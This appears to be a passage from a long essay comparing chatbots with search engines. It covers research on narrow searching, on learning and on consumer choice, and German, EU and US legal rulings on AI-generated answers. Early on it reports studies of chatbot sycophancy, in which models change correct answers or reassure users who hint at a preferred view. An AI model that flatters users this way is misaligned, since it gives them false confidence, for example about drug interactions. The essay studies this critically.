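Some newer models seem to have improved. Earlier research by Laban and others, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that ten models changed their answers 46% of the time when a user only asked "are you sure?" That test is too different from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' to measure progress exactly, but a failure rate near zero shows that a chatbot needn't be very sycophantic. Sycophancy therefore can't distinguish every chatbot from every book. It is still a problem for a user who doesn't know how sycophantic her own chatbot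 is, and companies have released newer models since these tests.

### Search engines and one-sided questions

Defenders of the tool view can reply that search engines also return results that reflect the slant of the user's query. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term for it. Those who thought it was healthy tended to write terms about benefits, and those who thought it was unhealthy tended to write terms about risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

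The wording then affected what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions on nuclear energy differed by 1.39 standard deviations. When other participants read ChatGPT's answers to the same phrases, the difference was 0.50. On future crime rates, the gap was larger with ChatGPT (0.53 against 0.29), and on petrol prices it was about the same for both tools. ChatGPT's replies mentioned the opposing view, but this didn't remove the effect.

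The effect can extend beyond opinions to behavior. In another of the studies, with 346 students, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Search engines can reinforce a mistaken belief without conversation or memory, but chatbots may lead people to ask more one-sided questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as cancelling student debt, and write a short essay. Some used a search engine, some a chatbot and some a chatbot with links. All three tools drew on the same balanced set of documents.

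| Lean towards the person's own view | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their queries | 1.5 points | 15.0 points | 16.2 points |
| In their essays | 35.4 points | 34.8 points | 34.8 points |
| In agreement with two new articles (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

The first two rows show the percentage of queries or sentences favouring the person's own side minus the percentage favouring the other side. Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, but their essays were no more one-sided and their opinions didn't shift further. But when they later read one article on each side, they favoured the one they already agreed with by a wider margin.

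The difference in queries may partly reflect how people write to each tool. A few keywords about student debt reveal no opinion, while people often write to a chatbot in full sentences and add their views. One participant called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy". People using the search engine were still selective when choosing what to read, opening more articles on their own side than on the other (4.5 against 3.3). But a chatbot that encourages people to state their opinions has more chances to agree with them.

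In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased some chatbots towards the user's view and others against it. People's queries favoured their own view by 43 points when the chatbot shared it, compared with 16 when the chatbot was neutral. They didn't rate the chatbot that shared their view as significantly more biased than the neutral one, but people whose chatbot opposed their view did notice the bias. A user may therefore notice a chatbot's bias only when it goes against her own view.

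### Matching a query and agreeing with a person

A search engine and a sycophantic chatbot may lead a person to the same sentence, but the search engine matches her query, while the chatbot agrees with her. Suppose the patient searches for "ibuprofen lisinopril safe" and finds a page that calls the combination safe. The page's author knew nothing about her, and a pessimist who typed the same words would probably get similar results. A sycophantic chatbot might reassure her and warn the pessimist, even if both asked the same question.

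One way to test this is to keep the question fixed and change only the information the tool has about the person asking. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with user profiles, some models endorsed claims that they would otherwise have challenged. Search results can also vary with the person, since search engines may use location and recent searches. But this changes which pages the person sees first, not the advice on each page.

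She can also correct more easily for how she worded a search, because she can see the query, replace "safe" with "risks" and compare the results. She may not remember what she told a chatbot weeks ago, or know that it is affecting the reply.

Despite this distinction, the page she found isn't strong evidence. If there are pages on both sides and she searches for one side, she will probably find a page that agrees with her whether or not she is right, so its agreement is as uninformative as a flatterer's. Looking for more than one side can help with both tools. When Leung and Urminsky instructed a chatbot to give a balanced answer covering several perspectives, people's beliefs changed, and they found its answers just as useful and relevant as narrower ones.

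### What agreement is worth

How much someone should learn from agreement depends on how often the source would have agreed with her if she had been wrong. Suppose a user is 60% sure of something. One source agrees with people 90% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong. Another agrees 90% of the time when they are right and 80% when they are wrong. These numbers are invented. If the first source agrees with her, the probability that she is right is

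(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%

For the second source, it is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 / 0.86, or about 63%

She has learned almost nothing from the second source. If she mistakes it for the first, she will be 93% sure when she should be 63% sure, even if each of its answers sounds reasonable.

Repetition makes the mistake worse. If she hears agreement three times and treats each as an independent opinion from a source of the first kind, she will be 99.9% sure. Three independent sources of the second kind would justify only about 68% confidence, and three replies from one chatbot justify less than that if they repeat the same error.

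Testing the second source on familiar subjects won't reliably reveal its tendency to agree with its user, because it looks most reliable to people who are usually right without it. Among people who are right 95% of the time, it gives the right verdict in more than 86% of cases, mostly by agreeing with them. Among people who are right 60% of the time, it gives the right verdict in 62% of cases, barely more than they would get right alone.

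The patient hints at the answer she wants when she says, "But I only take it once a week." Suppose she is 60% sure that her Sunday tablet is safe, and the chatbot replies that occasional use is less of a worry. The reply may be correct, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. But she can't tell from the wording whether the chatbot would also have reassured her if the tablet were dangerous. If it reassures 90% of the patients for whom a weekly tablet is safe and 80% of those for whom it isn't, the reply should raise her confidence only to about 63%.

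She can find out a little more by asking again without revealing her opinion. She could turn off the memory, start a new conversation, give her age and medical history, and ask what the risks are for someone on lisinopril who takes ibuprofen once a week. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that asking a question instead of making an assertion substantially changes how sycophantic models appear. If the reassurance disappears, her opinion probably influenced the first reply. If it remains, that is mildly encouraging, though the chatbot may be making the same mistake twice. She would get better evidence from the agreement of a pharmacist who sometimes refuses to sell people the painkiller they ask for.

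## What people learn and choose with each tool

A user may learn less from a chatbot than from a search, or make a worse choice, even if the chatbot's answer is accurate and doesn't flatter her. Someone starting a vegetable garden, for instance, needs more than one accurate sentence, such as advice on what to do when the seedlings die. Several research groups have tested whether people learn less or choose worse with a chatbot by randomly assigning them to a language model or an older tool.

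### Advice for a friend

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the largest set of experiments. Their paper *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven, with 10,462 participants in all. In most, people used either ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked to learn about a topic such as growing vegetables, and then wrote advice for a friend.

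ChatGPT users spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things than people who searched the web, according to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026). Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* describes the advice they wrote as shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

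To test whether more varied information explained Google's advantage, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Each person could type only one query, and the results were fixed in advance. In another version, everyone used Google to learn about leading a healthier life, but some saw ordinary links and others saw Google's AI summary. In both versions, people who read the summary came away with shallower knowledge. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't help much, since only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

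Melumad's explanation is that searching involves more "friction". People who search learn from having to open pages, interpret them and fit the information together, whereas a summary does that work for them.

This is plausible, but the experiments measured knowledge indirectly, through what people said they had learned, readers' ratings and software that analysed the advice. Participants did not have to use what they had learned to grow vegetables. Short advice could also reflect low effort rather than ignorance. Someone who has just read a summary from ChatGPT may think her friend could get the same summary in seconds, and see little point in writing it out.

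Hedrih adds that participants were paid to take part but earned no more for good advice, so people with something at stake might behave differently. The early experiments also had participants advise an imaginary friend, though the results held in later ones on topics that mattered to participants personally.

### Four familiar debates

A smaller experiment found no such difference. In *Search or Chat*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 194 people one of four statements, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Students should have to wear school uniforms". Participants listed arguments for and against the statement, researched it with a search engine or a chatbot, then listed arguments again and explained their own position. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would list fewer new arguments and reason less well.

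| Average | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| How much people felt they had learned (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

Only the difference in time is too large to put down to chance.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Their results are compatible with chatbot users learning between about 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more new arguments. Melumad and Yun's first experiment alone had 1,104 participants, enough to detect much smaller effects.

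The topics differed as well. Most people have already heard the main arguments about school uniforms, so participants had little to learn from either tool, whereas a beginner has a lot to learn about growing vegetables. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their participants were also unusual for a study of this kind, since 68% lived in South Africa and most had a university degree.

Different measures can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. One team counted arguments and the other rated advice, but both also asked people how much they had learned, and only Melumad and Yun's chatbot users reported learning less. Differences between the models can't explain everything either. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and a better model may teach better, but in Melumad and Yun's fixed version the summary contained the same facts as the websites.

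Effort seems to me a more promising explanation.

In Melumad and Yun's study, people who used a chatbot spent less time learning than those who searched the web, and seemed to learn less. In Yu and colleagues' study, chatbot users spent 46% longer than searchers and learned about as much. If learning depends on effort, chatbots harm learning mainly when they lead people to stop early. But the chatbot users in the second study may have spent the extra time just reading long replies. To test whether effort explains the results, researchers would have to make both groups spend the same amount of time on the task.

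Other research on learning is just as mixed. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that students who researched a question with a language model made less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but went into less depth. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on a test than students using traditional methods. But *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that mostly link language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. Those reviews concern education, where a teacher may decide how students use the tool, so their results may not apply to someone looking things up alone.

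### Choosing a car or an evening out

People also look things up to choose between options. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, they had to pick whichever of two cars had more cargo space for its length, which required finding figures and doing arithmetic. Participants used either a list of links from Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which could do both.

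The people with the language model finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries and enjoyed the experience more. When the model's information was reliable, they chose about as accurately as the searchers. But in the last task, the model tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier car look like the smaller one, and people relied on the wrong figure too readily. In a second experiment, colouring the doubtful figures made people substantially more likely to notice errors.

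*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) studied a choice with no correct answer. In the study, 362 people from New York and New Jersey picked an event from a catalogue of about 4,000 concerts, plays and matches. One group used a simple search box and filters for date and event type. Another typed requests to a chatbot, which replied with a short comment and a list of events. A third group had both tools.

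Allu and Kagan measured how much people valued the events they had picked by giving them a list of choices between a ticket and a sum of money, from $0 to $50. One in 20 participants then received whatever they had chosen in a randomly selected row. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because they might get a ticket when they would have preferred the cash.

| Average | Filters | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
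| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with it (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Types of event explored, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |

People with only the chatbot took longer and were less satisfied than people with filters or both tools. The only statistically significant difference in how much people valued their choice was between the chatbot group and the group with both tools. The chatbot group's disadvantage was largest among the 35% of people who had no particular event in mind. Among them, chatbot users valued their choice about $16 less than people with filters and $21 less than people with both tools. People looking for a specific artist or team did about equally well in all three groups. Newer models did no better than an older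 one, though the model affected only the wording of the replies, not which events the system found.

Allu and Kagan propose two mechanisms. The first, which they call an "echo chamber", is that people without a menu ask for what they imagine the catalogue contains. This is unrelated to the one-sided questions about politics that others have studied. One participant asked the chatbot for "food related events", when the catalogue had only music, sport, and arts and theatre. The second is "prompting fatigue". Chatbot users spent 37% of their time writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with 3% in the filter group, and were then more likely to settle for one of the first ten events they saw (63% against 49%).

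Because Allu and Kagan assigned the tools at random, they can show that the chatbot made people search more narrowly and wait longer, but not that these effects made people value their events less. Someone who takes an early result may be tired, or may have correctly judged that the rest of the list is no better.

The experiment also provides less evidence about search engines than the paper's title suggests, because Google's search box starts out as empty as a chatbot's. The filters are more like the contents page of a reference book, which shows readers what is there before they know to ask for it. Allu and Kagan have good evidence for keeping the filters, but chatbots are not the only tools that lack them.

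### The effect of a summary and the effect of conversation

A chatbot usually gives people a finished summary and lets them reply to it. Several of these experiments included only the summary. In Melumad and Yun's fixed version, people could send only one query. Spatharioti and colleagues instructed their model to refuse any question that referred to an earlier one. Conversation therefore can't explain why people wrote thinner advice in the first experiment or accepted wrong figures in the second.

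Yun also blames the summary. He told NMSU, his university's news service, that AI systems "don't just find information, they pre-package it". But encyclopedia editors also compare sources, decide what matters and print the result, which spares the reader that work. If missing that work makes knowledge shallow, people who read one encyclopedia article should also learn less than people who read several web pages.

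Melumad and Yun compared summaries with links and did not test encyclopedias. *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet* is one of the few studies to include other fixed sources. Medical students used ChatGPT, Google, a paper or a video to prepare for counseling patients, and those who used ChatGPT or Google gave more detailed answers than the others. This doesn't suggest that a chatbot teaches less than a fixed text, but the students may have written more only because the two online tools offered more information than a single paper or video.

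Conversation with a chatbot might make up for some of what people lose by reading a summary. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape*, had 20 university students spend ten minutes learning about the internet or the power grid with ChatGPT, and ten minutes learning about the other topic with Google. In interviews afterwards, one student complained that Google had led to three websites with different explanations, when the student at first wanted just one simple account. Students liked being able to ask ChatGPT to connect ideas or to explain something as it would to an eighth grader. Some also learned actively by having it write practice quizzes for them.

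These are students' opinions rather than test results, and many people don't use chatbots this way. *AI in the Classroom* reports that students at a British medical school treated ChatGPT "like Google, not like a tutor". They kept their exchanges short and rarely used a prompt the researchers had written to encourage a longer conversation. Yu and colleagues' participants sent about three prompts each. So even experiments that allow conversation may mostly measure the effect of reading summaries, and we know little about what people would learn from a long, probing conversation.

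### Browsing at home

Outside experiments, people can use more than one tool. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examined the browsing records of 4,394 Americans who began using language models regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. Afterwards, they visited a wider range of websites each week. They also used search engines more for a short time, but the later figures are too imprecise to show whether they eventually searched less.

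Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 people in more detail in 2025. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 different sites in sessions where they used both a chatbot and a search engine, 17.1 where they used only a search engine, and about 6 where they used only a chatbot. Much of this gap reflects how long the sessions lasted. After the researchers adjusted for session length and differences between people, combined sessions covered only about two more sites than search-only sessions, and the difference between chatbot-only and search-only sessions was no longer detectable.

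The researchers call these results descriptive, and the results don't show that chatbots make people explore. Someone may start using a chatbot because she is planning a house move, which would have sent her to dozens of websites anyway. The counts also include every site in a session, so a person who got a quick answer about ibuprofen and spent the next hour shopping would appear to have explored widely.

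Still, the figures are evidence against the prediction that people with chatbots will stop visiting other websites. They are also a reason to be cautious about applying the experiments to everyday life, because most experiments allow people only one tool. People who use both a chatbot and a search engine may be more like Allu and Kagan's third group, which had both tools and did at least as well as the group with filters.

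Melumad considers chatbots fine for quick factual answers but worries about people who want to understand a subject. Among the informational conversations that Gholami and colleagues classified, only about 4% asked factual questions, while roughly 60% asked for explanations. People seem to use chatbots most when they want to understand something, which is when a ready-made summary may hinder their learning.

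### Knowing less and being entitled to less

A person who learns less from a chatbot has a good reason to use it differently, but this isn't a difference in kind, because it doesn't change what she may infer from the answer or whom she may hold to account. People also learn less when Google puts a summary above its links, and the same may well be true of encyclopedias. *The calculator analogy* similarly suggests that language models probably affect learning in the same kinds of ways as earlier technologies, with greater opportunities and graver risks.

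A friend who receives detailed advice on growing tomatoes may assume that the adviser has compared several accounts and could say where they disagree. An adviser who has read only a chatbot's summary can't do that, but neither can one who has read only an encyclopedia article. Careful friends have always had to ask where advice came from, so chatbots may not put them in a new position.

For the patient with sore knees, shallow knowledge may be enough this Sunday. Its limits could matter more next year if her doctor adds a diuretic to her lisinopril. If she had worked through the label, she might remember that a diuretic makes it riskier to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, and ask again. But if she remembers only that one tablet a week is probably fine, she has no reason to ask again.

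## How courts and regulators have classified chatbots

The law partly determines whom a user can hold responsible for a wrong answer. In 2026 European authorities made two decisions that seem to conflict. On 28 May a German court decided that Google's AI summaries are Google's own statements, not search results. On 31 August the European Commission, which enforces much of the EU's digital law, classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

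### A publisher and a scam

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being traced. It advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

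The summary had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, which didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar summary. The two companies took Google to the Regional Court of Munich and won most of what they had asked for (LG München I, 2026).

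Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. If accepted, that argument would have largely protected it from liability, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine operator has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that no operator can investigate every page it lists.

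The Munich court gave several reasons for treating AI summaries differently. The summary was in its own words and had a structure found on none of the linked pages, with an opening verdict, a list of typical tricks and a section of advice. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of those pages, such as the supposed connection between the publisher and the other companies. The court also reasoned that only Google can influence the algorithms, that Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and that people can search the web perfectly well without AI summaries.

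The court also considered whom the publisher could sue if Google weren't responsible. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a false claim that took some work to disprove might have nobody to sue.

Google's lawyers replied that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that people normally remain liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since some people read nothing else. The AI summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link. The judges' view of how people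 read fits the experiments in which most participants never clicked a link.

The publisher's victory is limited. The court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages, and the rule it applied doesn't depend on whether Google was at fault. In June, Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the court's theory of liability unusual, even though the falsehood was ordinary.

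### Imitation perfumes and a mistaken identity

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026) sells branded perfumes. When people asked Google for "scent twins" of these perfumes, meaning cheaper imitations, its AI summaries named suppliers and linked to their websites. So did AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search. The claimant argued that Google was infringing its trademarks.

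Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it has some control over the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found neither. It held that Google doesn't control what the texts contain and only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

Law firms disagree about how far apart the two courts are. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sees "markedly different views" of the search operator's role and finds Berlin's more realistic. It notes that search engines have always processed information automatically, and warns that liability for every generated answer could make companies too restrictive. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds the decisions compatible because the summary in the Munich case had invented a connection, while every statement in the Berlin case had a link behind it and largely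 matched the ordinary search results.

This explains why the results differed, but the judges also described Google's role in ways that are hard to reconcile. If only Google can influence the algorithms, as the Munich court held, it seems odd to say that Google doesn't steer their output. Perhaps each court was right in a different sense, since Google designs the system and can change it, but nobody at the company chooses a particular sentence. Because nobody does, it is also hard to find anyone who has vouched for a chatbot's answer.

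A court in Aachen has since followed Munich and extended its reasoning to AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. When someone entered his name and the German word for being released from one's duties, AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter didn't help either. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the text, the court ordered Google to stop.

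The Aachen judges held that Google could easily have discovered the claims were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a poor test, because language models often back down when someone objects and may withdraw true claims as well as false ones. Comparing the text with the linked pages, as the Munich court suggested, is a better check.

heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports an earlier case in which a group of doctors objected to an AI summary that misdescribed an operation. Their application failed, but they had relied on competition law and complained of lost clicks, so the court did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

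### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites (or all those in one language), and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information.

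ChatGPT easily has enough users. OpenAI declared an average of 120.4 million monthly users for its search feature in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). By the time of the decision, it had reported around 159 million, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission therefore considers it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The designation covers ChatGPT itself, not only its search feature, and the announcement doesn't distinguish replies that draw on a web search from replies that don't.

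OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The Commission, together with the Irish regulator, can investigate how the service works, and fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. These duties concern the service as a whole, and the announcement does not make OpenAI liable to a patient for a single wrong statement about ibuprofen.

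Six months earlier, Verfassungsblog had argued for classifying chatbots by their function. Article 3(j) accepts results in any format, so a search engine needn't return a list of links, and people increasingly use chatbots where they once used search. Leaving ChatGPT out would "privilege form over function" and exempt a service that may keep more readers away from news sites than search engines do. The article cites research in which people clicked through to websites 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search. The Commission had already taken a similar approach under the Digital Markets Act. According to Search Engine Journal, a decision in July made chatbots that search the web eligible to receive search data from Google, provided they count as search engines under that law.

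The main legal difficulty is that an "intermediary" carries or stores what other people provide, whereas ChatGPT writes its replies. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT should count as a hosting service because it stores its users' feedback. This is not very convincing, because storing what users type makes OpenAI a host of their messages, not of ChatGPT's replies. A better argument is that ChatGPT also finds and links to other people's pages, as a search engine does, but this applies only to replies for which it searches the web.

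Another objection is that most ChatGPT use isn't looking things up, so a law aimed at search may miss the risks of other uses. The duties are also expensive. Verfassungsblog quotes estimates of $150 million and, from another source, €260 million a year for a single large platform, and concedes that such costs could protect the biggest companies from new competitors.

### Speech, product or someone else's content

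In the United States, the legal argument has been about whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, part of a product, or third-party content.

The third possibility matters because of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is partly why people rarely succeed in suing American search engines over the pages they list. The protection doesn't extend to information the service helped create, so it is a poor fit for sentences a chatbot writes. In a non-binding remark during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would not qualify.

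In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide, and the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the federal trial judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She also allowed the mother to treat the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas in the chatbot's output.

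*Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia, was closer to the Munich case. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The journalist didn't believe it. Walters sued for defamation and lost, partly because the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about its reliability.

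The Georgia court therefore accepted a defence similar to the one the Munich court rejected. The facts can explain part of the difference. The journalist had seen warnings and knew how to check, while the summary in the Munich case carried no warning and could reach anyone who typed in the shop's name. American law also generally makes defamation harder to prove than German law does.

American law also gives little protection to people who rely on reference books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to check them. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots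 use them as technical tools, much like a compass.

If bad advice about ibuprofen harmed the patient, an American court might have to decide whether the chatbot is more like the encyclopedia or the chart. Judge Conway's distinction between defects and ideas doesn't settle this, because a wrong sentence about kidneys is an idea the chatbot expressed but may also result from a defect in how the company built it.

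### Who made the statement, and what people are using

The decisions from Munich and Brussels are compatible if a service can be a search engine and something else as well. The Munich judges had to decide who had made a particular false statement, while the Commission had to decide what kind of service people were using and whether it had enough users to justify extra duties.

| Decision | What the authority had to decide | Result |
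|---|---|---|
| Munich, 28 May | Whose statement is a false AI summary about a company? | Google's |
| Berlin, 1 June | Does Google use a trademark when its AI texts mention it? | No |
| European Commission, 31 August | Is ChatGPT a search engine with enough users for extra duties? | Yes |
| Aachen, 24 September | Is Google responsible for a false AI Mode answer about a person? | Yes |

Google's search service already has both classifications. The Commission designated it a very large search engine before any of these cases, and the Munich court still held Google responsible for some of the text it displays there. Similarly, a bookshop that prints its own city guide is a retailer for most of what it sells and the publisher of the guide. Licensing it as a shop doesn't decide who is responsible for a libel in the guide.

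The Munich judges wrote that Google could not rely on the DSA's protection for hosts because it was not acting only as a host. They also noted that this protection still allows national courts to order a company to stop a violation. If a court applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT, OpenAI could have the duties of a search engine and still be responsible for false statements in ChatGPT's replies.

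The two approaches could still conflict over the word "intermediary". If courts treated everything ChatGPT writes as OpenAI's own statement, OpenAI could argue that it isn't an intermediary and that the designation is therefore unlawful. But it would then give up a useful defence in cases like the one in Munich.

### What a legal label can show

None of these decisions shows whether a chatbot itself asserts anything. The Munich court called the summary Google's own statement, yet it gave Google's right to free expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. Judges can attribute a statement to a company even if nobody there believed it, just as they can hold an owner liable for a dog's bite. One of the court's reasons was practical, since the publisher might otherwise have had no remedy. If a higher court reversed the ruling, that would not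 change how Google's summaries work or how much reason readers have to believe them.

Accountability is different because it depends partly on what courts decide. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a list of links and a text that a language model writes from them will differ in kind. So far, though, the rulings protect the people an answer is about. The claimants were a publisher, a perfume seller and a doctor, and none of them had asked Google for advice. A patient who took a tablet because of a chatbot's mistake would need a different legal claim, and would have to prove much more than that the chatbot's words count as the company's own.

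The German cases also give little support to the idea that conversation sets chatbots apart. The Munich court held Google responsible for an AI summary, which is not a conversation, because the summary contained claims of its own. The Aachen court applied the same reasoning to AI Mode, where users can ask follow-up questions. The Berlin court ruled in Google's favour, but it also treated AI summaries and AI Mode alike. By the Munich court's standard, an AI-written answer is more like a reference book than a page of search results, because a book's publisher is also responsible for defamatory statements in it.
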